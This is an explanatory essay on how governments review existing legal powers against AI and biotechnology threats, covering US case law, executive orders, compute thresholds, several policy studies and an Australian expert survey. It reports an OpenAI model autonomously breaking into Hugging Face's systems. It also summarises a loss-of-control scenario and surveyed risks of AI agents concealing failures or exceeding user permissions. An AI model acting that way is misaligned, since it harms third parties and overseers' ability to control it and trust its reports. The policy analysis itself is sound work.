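# Reviewing Existing Government Authorities for Their Fit to AI and Biotechnology Threats

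## Legal authority, fit and gap

A government that faces a new threat usually asks first which powers it already has. A review of authorities is a systematic check of which existing legal powers apply to a threat and where none does. An authority is a legal power that lets a named official or agency take a specified kind of action, such as refusing an export licence, inspecting a laboratory or making a factory fill government orders first. Fit is how well the power's coverage, trigger and permitted measures match the threat. Most published reviews are American, and the vocabulary follows American law.

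### The technology and the threats

A US statute quoted in *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. Massey, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, divides AI into computing power, data and algorithms. He finds that the United States has had some success in regulating hardware and data, and more trouble with software.

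A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists of its weights, which are numbers learned in training, and the program that runs them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's supervision. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights secret, which makes them worth stealing. A biological design tool is a narrower AI model, trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or genetic sequences.

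Two of the four threats that come up repeatedly are AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI help with biological weapons. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. For biological weapons, a general model could raise a person's knowledge and skill, or a design tool could propose a harmful sequence. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) cautions that somebody must still physically make and test such a design, and that it may not work. Much of the existing law applies to that physical step.

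Theft of model weights is the third threat. In a June 2026 memo, the president told national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The last is an AI system that acts outside its operators' control. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, on its own (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI calls it the most severe activity of this kind it has identified from its models (*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). Computer-crime law fits such cases poorly because it requires a person who meant to break in, and here it is hard to say who that was.

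Other lists of threats differ, and Massey's adds influence operations, espionage and military uses. The choice of list affects the result of a review because a legal power fits particular threats rather than "AI" in general.

### From statute to guidance

Below the Constitution, the main source of legal power in the United States is the statute, an act that Congress passes. Congress seldom settles every detail itself and instead delegates, giving the president or an agency power to act within stated limits. Agencies use delegated power to write regulations, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments. Regulations bind companies and individuals. Agencies also issue guidance, which ranks lowest, to explain how they read the law or to recommend good practice. Guidance by itself binds nobody outside the government.

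Executive orders fit awkwardly into this ladder. They are written directives from the president that can look like legislation, but no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress. Courts accept the practice, which goes back to George Washington, provided that an order's legal effect stems "either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". An order can direct how officials use a power that a statute or the Constitution already supplies, but it cannot create a new power.

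The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional. No statute authorised the seizure, and five years earlier Congress had rejected seizure as a way of settling labour disputes.

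Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which sorts presidential action by its relation to Congress, than on the majority opinion. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. A president who acts against the will of Congress can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot limit. Jackson placed the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had written its own procedures for seizing plants and Truman had not used them.

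Congress can also supply the missing authority later. Richards gives the example of President Harding's 1923 order creating a petroleum reserve in Alaska. It was unclear whether Harding had the power to include submerged land, but the Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified the order in a later statute.

A recent AI order shows what a president can do without new legislation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing computer-crime statutes against people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors already had the power to do this. The order also sets up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It states that it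 does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also supplies no money, since agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations".

An administration may decline to regulate because it prefers not to, so we cannot yet infer that the government had looked for a licensing power and found none. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the White House announced a further order and an accord with industry that September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

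Executive orders are also easy to undo, whereas repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to write regulations requiring developers of powerful models to report on their activities and safety tests. When the law firm Steptoe published its survey *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024), the policy was only partly in place. Commerce had proposed a rule requiring cloud-computing providers to verify their foreign customers, and the federal standards agency had issued draft guidance. Steptoe noted that such standards "are not laws", though later rules or contracts could make them binding. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Linklaters recounts in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

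### The five parts of an authority

Knowing that a power exists settles little. A reviewer has to take it apart, and each part can fail separately.

| Part | Question | Gap if the part fails |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Which official or agency may act? | Holder gap: no suitable body has the power |
| Coverage | Which things, activities and people does the power reach? | Coverage gap: the threat involves something outside that reach |
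| Trigger | What finding or event does the law require first? | Trigger gap: officials cannot make the finding, or can make it only too late |
| Measures | What may the holder do? | Remedy gap: the permitted measures would not stop the harm |
| Resources | What staff, information and money support the power? | Capacity gap: the power is adequate on paper but the agency cannot use it |

Suppose, for example, that Congress passed an Industrial Designs Protection Act in 1994. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a foreign government has tried to obtain a sensitive design, the Act lets the Secretary order any manufacturer that holds the design to lock it up and log visitors. Congress funds six inspectors. Thirty years later, intelligence officers warn that a foreign service plans to enter an AI company's network and copy the weights of a frontier model. Can the Secretary use the Act?

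The Act gives this power to the Secretary of Commerce, an office that still exists. If Congress had given it to the director of a bureau it later abolished, the inquiry might end there. Coverage is less certain, because it is not obvious that model weights, a file of learned numbers, are a "design" or that an AI company is a "manufacturer". The government could argue that weights are the blueprint of the product, and the company would reply that Congress had drawings and machine parts in mind. If a court sides with the company, there is a coverage gap and the Act cannot be used against this threat.

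A careful reviewer should still check for other gaps, because Congress might fix that one and leave the rest. The Act applies only after an attempt has been made, but the warning concerns a plan, and a thief who succeeds on the first attempt would have the weights before the Act applied. A criminal gang working for itself would never meet the trigger at all. The measures the Act allows are also a poor fit, since locks and visitor logs do little against an intruder who arrives over the network. Even if the Act allowed orders about network security, its six inspectors, who know about factory gates, could not tell whether the company had obeyed.

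Each of these failures needs a different remedy. If the narrow meaning of "design" came from a Commerce regulation, Commerce could widen it as far as the statute allowed, but if it came from the statute, only Congress could change it. Paying for inspectors would require an appropriation. The president could order the Secretary to treat intelligence warnings as urgent, but could not add network security to the list of measures.

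Coverage gaps often start with a definition that made sense when it was written. Several governments chose to identify frontier models by the number of computing operations used to train them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites thresholds of 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in a US framework for controlling AI exports. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

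Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, argued that a rule relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models and had already left the Hugging Face incident outside its scope, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so the proposal is not an obvious attempt to burden rivals.

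The June 2026 order instead defines a "covered frontier model" by its performance in classified tests of cyber capability. More efficient training cannot bring a model below that kind of threshold. But someone has to test the model first, and in a voluntary framework the developer decides whether that happens. The definition would also exclude a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking.

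Whether an exclusion counts as a gap depends on the threat under review. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a hostile country. This exclusion is central to a review of biological design tools but hardly matters to a review of laboratory accidents.

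### Unused powers, overlaps and other kinds of review

An agency that has done nothing about a threat may lack the power to act, or may have a power it has never used. Inaction alone doesn't show which. Both problems arose in the steel case, where Truman did not try the statutory procedures and claimed a power that did not exist.

A statute remains in force when it goes unused, but disuse can weaken the case for reading it in a new way. From the enactment of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 1977 until 2025, no president used it to impose tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act's power to "regulate" imports does not include tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). The act plainly covers imports, and even lets the president prohibit them, so the dispute was about which measures it permits.

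Chief Justice Roberts found the long silence "telling". Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, which relied on the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for action of extraordinary economic or political significance. Three more justices reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text. Past practice can also support a president's claim to a power. Richards recalls a 1915 decision that upheld a power to reserve public land, though no specific statute conferred it, after presidents had issued at least 252 such orders without objection from Congress. Applying an old power to model weights will usually be a first use, without such a record to support it, so a reviewer needs to find fairly clear words in the statute.

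Legal authorities overlap when two or more of them reach the same conduct. Stealing weights might break computer-crime, trade-secret and export-control laws at once, and the difficulty then is deciding which agency leads. Gaps can exist alongside overlaps, so the number of applicable laws is poor evidence of coverage. Steptoe disputed the common complaint that AI lacks law, in a long paper on the national security rules that already applied to it. Massey makes a similar point but finds a gap that several of the rules share. Massey argues that controls on foreign investment and exports depend on transactions, and that a person can download open-source software without one. If that is right, adding another transaction-based power would not close the gap.

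People also confuse reviews of authorities with threat assessments. A good threat assessment can set out who might cause harm, by what means and with what probability, without discussing the law. One bill before Congress, S. 4363, would combine the two by requiring the next biodefence threat assessment to cover both the risks of engineering biology and how to modernise the relevant authorities.

A deregulatory review looks for rules to repeal. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists the January 2025 order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" among the administration's AI orders. That order had agencies review actions taken under the revoked Biden order for this purpose. The lawyers doing a deregulatory review may compile much the same inventory as a review of authorities would, but they ask what each rule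 costs and whether it obstructs policy. A reporting duty they mark for repeal as a burden could be an agency's only way to learn that a dangerous model exists.

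## Four ways to review existing authorities

The starting point for an inventory of legal powers affects which gaps turn up. Three American studies from July 2024 and an Australian one from 2025 started in four different places: the statute book, a single agency, an imagined emergency and a panel of experts. The American studies predate President Trump's revocation of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, so parts of them describe law that has since changed.

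### The statute book

In a 2024 memo for the Institute for Law & AI, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues asked how much of a licensing system for AI the US government could build without Congress. They first described the system, which they call "AI Oversight". The government would track and license both the hardware used to make frontier models and the creation of the models, and would license their release. They then searched federal law for anything that might contribute to one of these aims.

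The memo deliberately includes some powers that its authors expect nobody to use, and others that would face serious legal challenges if used. Its eleven sections run from the most relevant powers to the least. The authors estimate how likely the government is to use each power for oversight, using phrases such as "reasonably likely" because they thought percentages would suggest too much confidence. They don't estimate the likely outcome of a lawsuit, which would depend on exactly how officials used the power.

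All 15 rows in the memo's summary table relate to creation, 13 to release and eight to hardware. On a quick reading, the government has plenty of ways to control release and is weakest on hardware.

Only six rows bear on all three aims, and they hold the only powers judged to be already in use or reasonably likely to be used. Three are separate parts of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defence. The others are the export control regulations, the emergency law on foreign transactions, and conditions on federal funding. These six make up most of the eight hardware rows but fewer than half of the 13 release rows. Most of the other release rows hold laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as the Atomic Energy Act's ban on disclosing nuclear weapons data.

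These counts are rough because the table includes any power that might help with an aim, however slightly. The entries are also somewhat uncertain. The table lists export controls under both tracking and licensing, while the section on export controls in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* lists only licensing.

The authors say existing powers could not supply the whole system, and they base this on the proper role of Congress. Presidents do not normally create a comprehensive licensing programme for a transformative technology on their own, and the authors think that in the vast majority of cases they should not.

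The table also suggests a more practical reason, which is that none of the six stronger powers lets the government license the training of a model. They let it demand information, put its own contracts first, subsidise production, restrict exports and foreign dealings, or attach conditions to federal money. If a company trained a model in the United States with private funds, exported nothing and sold nothing to the government, officials could ask it for information. To stop the training, they would have to stretch a power over industrial supplies, for example by allocating scarce chips only to companies that met certain conditions. Bullock and colleagues consider this unlikely and call it an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Defense Production Act.

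Several of these entries need rechecking in 2026. The memo lists the Defense Production Act as already in use because the Biden order relied on it to make developers report, but the Act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling is relevant to the emergency powers entry.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, so courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. This makes a new reading of an old statute a riskier basis for a regulation. Charlie Bullock, the memo's lead author, has since studied the ruling's implications for federal AI regulations, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

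### One agency

Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024), in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, chose a much smaller target. Working at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they designed a procedure for an informed person who is not an expert, and tried it on commercial aviation. It goes roughly as follows:

1. List the industries likely to adopt AI and choose one. They chose transport.
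2. Narrow it to a field within the industry, and then to particular uses of AI. They settled on air traffic control and the systems on board aircraft.
3. Find the department with jurisdiction over the industry and the agency within it that oversees the field. Here these were the Department of Transportation and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).
4. Identify the offices inside the agency that deal with each use, and the statutes that give those offices their powers.
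5. Compare the agency's present rules and processes with what AI does, or soon could do, in each use.

The procedure also works in reverse. An adviser to the Secretary of Transportation could start with the department's offices and ask where AI comes up in each office's work.

Corrigan and colleagues concluded that the FAA did not appear to need any further legal authority over onboard systems. A commercial aircraft may not fly without FAA certification, and the office responsible for certification already oversees all the technology on board. The FAA also licenses pilots and approves their training. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, the researchers quote the agency's duty of "prescribing minimum standards required in the interest of safety" for aircraft and their parts, which applies with or without AI. In air traffic control, the head of the FAA may develop, test and evaluate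 new systems and define how they must perform. The researchers thought that existing law, perhaps with some amendments, gave the agency a basis for governing AI there too.

They were less satisfied with how the FAA had used those powers. Its software checks depend on "repeatable and deterministic results", but an AI system may respond differently in two situations that look identical to the pilot. The certification process does not consider the quality of the data used to train a model. Pilots would need training on these quirks and on automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system proposes. In air traffic control, the FAA helps develop ground systems that it then certifies itself.

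Two shortages underlie these problems, and both probably exist across government. The FAA did not appear to employ the AI experts it would need to rewrite its processes, and nobody had settled on good ways to test AI systems. The agency has dealt with earlier staff shortages by handing some certification work to outside parties, and watchdogs have complained for years that it supervises those parties poorly.

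None of these is a coverage gap. The FAA could revise its own regulations and training requirements without asking Congress for a new power, although it might well have to ask for money. The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in 2018 and 2019, show how much the use of a power matters. The FAA already had the power to certify the aircraft and approve the training, but changes to a flight system had made it harder for pilots to override, and investigators found that pilots had not received adequate notice or training.

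The paper acknowledges that it probably missed some relevant powers. Its choice of aviation is a larger limitation, because one agency has long supervised a well-defined product in that field and the law requires permission before anyone uses it. Frontier models have no equivalent of the FAA, and the paper accepts that some chatbots may not fall neatly under any agency.

Covering more agencies does not necessarily solve this. *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report from the policy research organisation Center for American Progress, has chapters that set out an agency's current work on AI, the powers it could invoke and recommendations for using them. Each chapter can be read alone, which is convenient for an agency's lawyers, but a threat that no agency is responsible for has no obvious place in such a report.

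The aviation findings have held up better than the licensing memo because they rest on permanent statutes. Only the modest hopes for recruitment and testing standards depended on the Biden order.

### Three imagined emergencies

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) starts from the threat. It adapts scenario analysis, which governments use to prepare for crises they cannot predict in detail. For each threat, the authors wrote a plausible story and worked out how the federal government could detect the threat, how officials could prevent it or respond, and where the effort would fail. In this desk exercise, the same four authors wrote the stories and judged the government's performance.

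In the loss-of-control scenario, a company lets a new model take over much of its AI research, which speeds up about tenfold. Safety staff, who can no longer check the model's work, ask for a pause. The company's leaders refuse because they fear a less cautious rival, and the model eventually escapes human control. In the theft scenario, the developer decides to pause, but a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and continues the work without adequate safeguards. In the biological weapons scenario, a company publishes a model's weights after safety tests satisfy its executives, and within months somebody finds a cheap way around the safeguards.

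The stories depend on assumptions that researchers dispute, such as that AI could rapidly accelerate AI research and that developers may be unable to control the goals of their systems. The authors say only that these assumptions are plausible, and they concede that some of the scenarios would be considerably less likely if all of them were false.

The first weakness they found was that officials might not learn of a danger. In the loss-of-control and biological scenarios, the company's own employees notice the danger before anyone else. Under the Biden order, a developer that noticed an alarming ability outside a formal safety test had no duty to tell the government. Even a company that did report a problem might not have had to do anything about it.

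A warning that reached the government could still fail to reach the right people. A junior official might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not understand why a model that is good at AI research matters for national security. Even if the right people did receive the warning, they would have had little preparation for deciding what to do.

In the theft and biological scenarios, the paper focuses almost entirely on prevention, since nobody can recall weights once they are out. This is perhaps its most useful point for a review of authorities, because a power that officials can use only after harm has occurred would be nearly worthless in either scenario, however broad its coverage.

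Many of the ten recommendations are ways to get or handle information, such as regular interviews with company staff, a hotline run by people who understand AI, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.

The paper says less about legal authority. It proposes that the government halt the model's development and secure its weights within 48 hours of detecting runaway AI research, and it expects that the government would then probably nationalise AI development. The response plan does not name a statute that would allow any of this. Truman's lawyers lost the steel seizure case because they had no such statute, and a reviewer who looked only at the scenario would not know whether the plan was lawful.

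The reporting duty that the paper proposed strengthening lost its legal basis when the Biden order was revoked, and the early access framework of June 2026 is voluntary. In July 2026, OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's systems, a real example of the detection problem. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the European Union's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The article contrasts this with recent assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

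### Sixty-four experts in Australia

Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, says AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort" (University of Queensland, 2026). It wanted the government to pause its plans for mandatory rules on high-risk AI until a gap analysis had shown which risks existing regulators could handle.

Good Ancestors, a charity, published the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, by Sadler, Grundy, Freeman and Sherburn, in August 2025. They asked 64 experts in fields including AI, public policy, cybersecurity and law about five threats, using a method adapted from the United Kingdom's national risk assessment. For each threat, the experts judged whether current government measures were adequate. They also estimated how likely the threat was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and how severe that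 harm would be. The charity set out the results in *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the government on cybersecurity.

| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Moderate or greater harm likely within five years | Significant to catastrophic harm if it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent: an AI agent fails at its task and conceals it or makes errors | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent: an AI agent exceeds what its user allowed | 80% | 47% | 43% |
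| Misuse of open-weight models | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

The percentages are shares of the experts. "Likely" means a chance of at least 55 per cent. Moderate harm starts at nine deaths or A$20 million in economic cost, and significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million. Fifty-four per cent of the experts expected that a loss of control, if it happened, would be catastrophic, with over 1,000 deaths or more than A$20 billion in costs.

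The experts' top priority was access to dangerous capabilities. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) puts the chance of at least moderate harm from such access at 40 to 50 per cent over five years. For loss of control, the figure is 10 to 20 per cent. The article compares that with the risk of a pandemic, using a British benchmark because Australia has no national risk assessment of its own.

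Their main conclusion is that nobody in Australia is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI, although the country has one regulator for AI in medical devices and another for AI in aircraft. This is compatible with what Corrigan and colleagues found at the FAA, since the Australian authors agree that the aviation regulator is the right body for aviation.

There are reasons to be cautious about the percentages. The ratings of inadequacy all fall between 78 and 93 per cent, and with 64 respondents the difference between 78 and 86 per cent is about five people. An expert who thought the government had done too little about AI in general could have answered "inadequate" five times without considering any particular law. Good Ancestors also helps to organise a campaign, Australians for AI Safety, and favours an Australian AI Act, so a different organiser might have chosen a different panel.

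The wording of the question matters more for a legal review. The experts rated government *measures*, but Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the press release for the study, reported that current *laws* were inadequate. Laws can be adequate when measures are not, as at the FAA, where the statutes were broad enough but the processes were out of date. The same may be true of Australian biosecurity. In May 2026 more than 125 AI experts, biosecurity experts and members of the public urged action on the screening of DNA orders. According to DISR's *Open letter to Minister Collins* (2026), released by Australia's industry department, they wanted the government to activate biosecurity powers it already had.

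The government's National AI Plan left out the mandatory requirements for high-risk AI that the government had earlier proposed, according to Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'*. The government also created an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million. The institute can only advise and relies on existing regulators to enforce the law, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*.

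Expert surveys can be more informative about the law when they ask why a government would fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) announced in September a survey of American national security professionals, conducted with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 111 respondents pointed to long underinvestment in testing and a lack of independent evaluation, which leave the government unable to verify what AI companies claim about their models. A legislator could take specific steps to close this capacity gap.

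### The same threat under each method

Suppose a company announces that next month it will publish the weights of a model that could help people make a dangerous pathogen. A lawyer working from the statutes would find 13 promising rows in the table by Bullock and colleagues, but would soon rule most of them out. Export rules generally do not cover software that its owner has made available to everyone, and funding conditions bind only companies that want federal money. The lawyer would then know precisely why each power falls short.

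The same lawyer might overlook the suppliers of made-to-order DNA, whose checks on customers could stop an attack whatever the model can do. Bullock and colleagues included laws on pathogens but assessed them as possible ways of licensing AI. All their aims concerned AI hardware and models, so later safeguards such as customer checks were outside the scope of their review.

A reviewer using the CSET procedure would have trouble choosing an agency. Health officials have powers over laboratories and the Commerce Department has powers over exports, but neither clearly oversees the publication of an AI model. A reviewer who picked one of them could report accurately on that agency and still miss that no one is responsible for the decision to publish.

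A scenario writer would probably notice that the government has a month, that some of the company's scientists have doubts, and that publication is irreversible. The writer might recommend forbidding the release without saying who could forbid it. The review would also be limited to the scenario the writer chose. If the writer had imagined a thief instead of a publisher, the review would be about security.

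The panel of experts would tell a minister that the problem is serious and the response inadequate, but not whether to draft a bill, amend a regulation or hire biologists.

These weaknesses differ enough that it makes sense to combine the methods. Expert judgement can help choose the threats, and a scenario can divide each threat into stages at which somebody might intervene. Reviewers can then search the statutes for who could lawfully act at each stage and what finding they would have to make first. The CSET procedure is most useful last, to check whether the agency that holds the power could use it in practice.

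### Do agencies see only what their tools can fix?

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, made a broader criticism in a 2026 briefing paper on US biosecurity. The paper argues that the system has a "streetlight effect", named after the habit of searching where the light is best, in which each part recognises and acts on only the concerns that its existing tools can address. If this is right, agencies that review their own powers will mostly conclude that those powers fit, because they will never consider the problems that the powers don't address.

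The paper gives four examples of existing authorities that leave gaps. Safety guidelines from the National Institutes of Health bind institutions that receive federal funding, but leave out much privately funded research. The Federal Select Agent Program controls a short list of pathogens, so researchers who use anything else may conclude that security is not their concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls on dual-use goods, cannot address a danger that does not involve an export. The United States implements the Biological Weapons Convention with a focus on states and on the intention to make weapons, which leaves out civilian research that others could misuse.

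All four examples are evidence of limited coverage, but they are weaker evidence for the claim about what agencies *recognise*. The select agent example concerns the attitude of researchers, not that of the officials who run the programme. The export bureau example leaves out the bureau's power to survey industries under the Defense Production Act. Bullock and colleagues explain that the Commerce Department used this power to ask developers for safety test results under the Biden order. Commerce had therefore found a way to examine something that export controls did not cover. However, the bureau's previous assessment of the American AI sector dated from 1994, so it had not examined the sector often.

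The description of biological weapons law is also a little too narrow, though the point about intention still holds. According to the memo's summary, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act forbids knowingly attempting to develop, produce or possess biological agents for use as weapons, whether or not a state is involved.

Aviation provides a clearer counterexample. In August 2022 the FAA acknowledged in a research plan that its methods for checking software would probably have to expand to deal with AI. The agency had recognised a problem that its tools could not yet solve. Gene synthesis, the making of DNA to order, is similar, and the Federation's own evidence weakens its claim. It complains that the government took thirteen years to update its guidance on screening orders. But officials had evidently noticed the danger, because they had already issued guidance on it. They lacked a binding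 rule, or the will to make one.

A weaker version of the claim holds despite these objections: agencies often know about dangers outside their remit, but they have little reason to study them closely and no power to act on them, so the knowledge may go unused. The Federation proposes identifying concerns before choosing tools, and keeping the two tasks independent. The scenario study and the Australian survey meet the first condition, since both began with threats. Bullock and colleagues set their aims before they looked at any statute, but those aims already assumed licensing as the tool. The CSET procedure meets the condition when it starts from the uses of AI, but not when an adviser runs it in reverse from the department's own offices, as a department asked to review itself would probably do.

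## Reviews ordered by presidents and Congress

Presidents and Congress can order reviews that extend beyond a single department. They can decide who must conduct a review, when it is due, whether outsiders may read the findings, and whether anyone must act on them. They have ordered such reviews for biotechnology since the 1980s and for AI since 2019, with very uneven results.

### The Coordinated Framework for biotechnology

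In 1984 the Reagan administration formed a working group of federal agencies to decide whether existing law could deal with genetically engineered organisms. Researchers wanted to test engineered microbes outdoors, and some members of Congress thought the field needed its own statute. The group compiled an index of relevant laws. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the group's conclusions in June 1986 as the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology.

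The group concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate. In its view, genetic engineering did not by itself make a product dangerous, so regulators should judge a product by its properties and intended use. By that standard, most products already had a regulator. The Food and Drug Administration would handle engineered foods and drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would handle pesticides, and the Agriculture Department would handle crops and plant pests. Where two agencies had jurisdiction, one would lead.

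Agencies had to interpret some of the old statutes broadly. The EPA decided that an engineered microbe could be a "new chemical substance" under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress had passed in 1976 with industrial chemicals in mind. This gave the EPA authority over microbes not covered by other product laws, and it issued detailed rules for them in 1997. An agency that tried to stretch a statute to cover model weights today could not rely on courts to defer to its interpretation under Chevron.

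The Agriculture Department was the hard case because its 1987 regulation relied on statutes that protect crops from pests. The rule covered an engineered plant if its developer had used genetic material from a listed plant pest or had used such an organism to carry new genes into the plant. This included nearly all early engineered crops, because developers usually inserted genes with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. Coverage therefore depended on how the developer made the plant, although the Framework was meant to base regulation on the product.

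Developers then changed their methods. The lawn-care company Scotts made a Kentucky bluegrass that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate. It inserted the genes with a gene gun, which fires DNA-coated metal particles into plant cells, and used nothing from a plant pest. In July 2011 the department confirmed that the grass fell outside its rule. The decision did not depend on how the plant behaved in the field. An earlier Scotts grass with the same tolerance had come under the rule and had already spread beyond its trial fields in Oregon. In 2016 the department gave a similar answer about a mushroom that a researcher had edited to resist browning.

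The coverage gap was in the regulation, not the statutes, and the department could have closed it without going to Congress. Since 2000 the Plant Protection Act had also given the department a power over noxious weeds, which applies regardless of how a plant was made. The department considered using that power for the bluegrass and decided that the grass did not warrant federal control. The 1986 Framework was therefore right that a suitable power existed, but nobody made sure that the rules were updated to match it.

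Later administrations revisited the Framework several times. In 1992 OSTP told agencies to base their oversight on the risk an organism posed in its setting, regardless of how it was made. In 2015 the White House ordered an update. The version published in January 2017 set out which agency handles which kind of product but, like the 1992 guidance, did not change the law.

The Agriculture Department changed its rule in 2020 to consider a plant's traits and exempt some edited plants. A federal court in California struck down the new rule in December 2024, which restored the test that had left out the bluegrass. President Biden had ordered agencies in 2022 to identify gaps and ambiguities in the Framework, but President Trump revoked that order in March 2025.

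The 1986 group could sort biotechnology by product because it is eventually sold as a drug, a crop or a pesticide. A general-purpose AI model can't be sorted this way because its intended use isn't narrow enough.

### An inventory that few agencies filed

Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed in February 2019, was probably the closest thing to an order for a government-wide review of authorities over AI. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies' spending and regulations for the president, 180 days to issue guidance. Agencies with regulatory powers then had 180 days to review those powers and submit plans. OMB issued its guidance, *M-21-06*, in November 2020, about 15 months late. The plans were due in May 2021, after President Biden had taken office.

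OMB's guidance required agencies to describe the statutes that direct or authorise them to regulate the development or use of AI, according to the Center for American Progress's *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (2024). This is the core of a review of authorities. But OMB also wrote that "forbearing from new regulation may be appropriate in some cases" and that agencies should consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, so an agency had little to gain from finding that it held a broad power.

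Most agencies did not respond, as far as outsiders could tell. In October and November 2022, some 18 months after the deadline, Lawrence, Cui and Ho looked for plans from 41 agencies that were probably subject to the requirement. Their paper, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), reports that around 88 per cent had failed to comply. The Center for American Progress singles out the Department of Health and Human Services as the notable exception. That department helps run the federal controls on dangerous pathogens, so its list is somewhat useful for biosecurity, but a government-wide inventory needs the other agencies' lists too.

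The failure extended beyond the plans. Lawrence and colleagues reviewed, line by line, Executive Order 13859, the AI in Government Act of 2020, and a 2020 order on the government's own use of AI. They identified 45 requirements and could verify that the government had carried out fewer than 40 per cent of them. About half of the agencies had not published an inventory of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

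The researchers relied on public documents, so they may have missed plans that agencies sent privately to OMB. Any such plans would raise the count, but they would not have helped Congress or anyone else learn which powers existed.

Lawrence and colleagues blamed vague instructions and a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership. An earlier version of their study, Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), called this a "leadership vacuum and capacity gap". They cite an estimate that less than 2 per cent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60 per cent went into industry. They recommend that future mandates state which agencies must comply, what counts as AI, and how to interpret an agency's failure to respond.

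The advice about silence is especially relevant to a review of authorities, because an agency that files nothing may have no power over AI or may not have looked. Requiring every agency to file a response, even if only to state that it found no relevant power, would distinguish the two cases with little effort.

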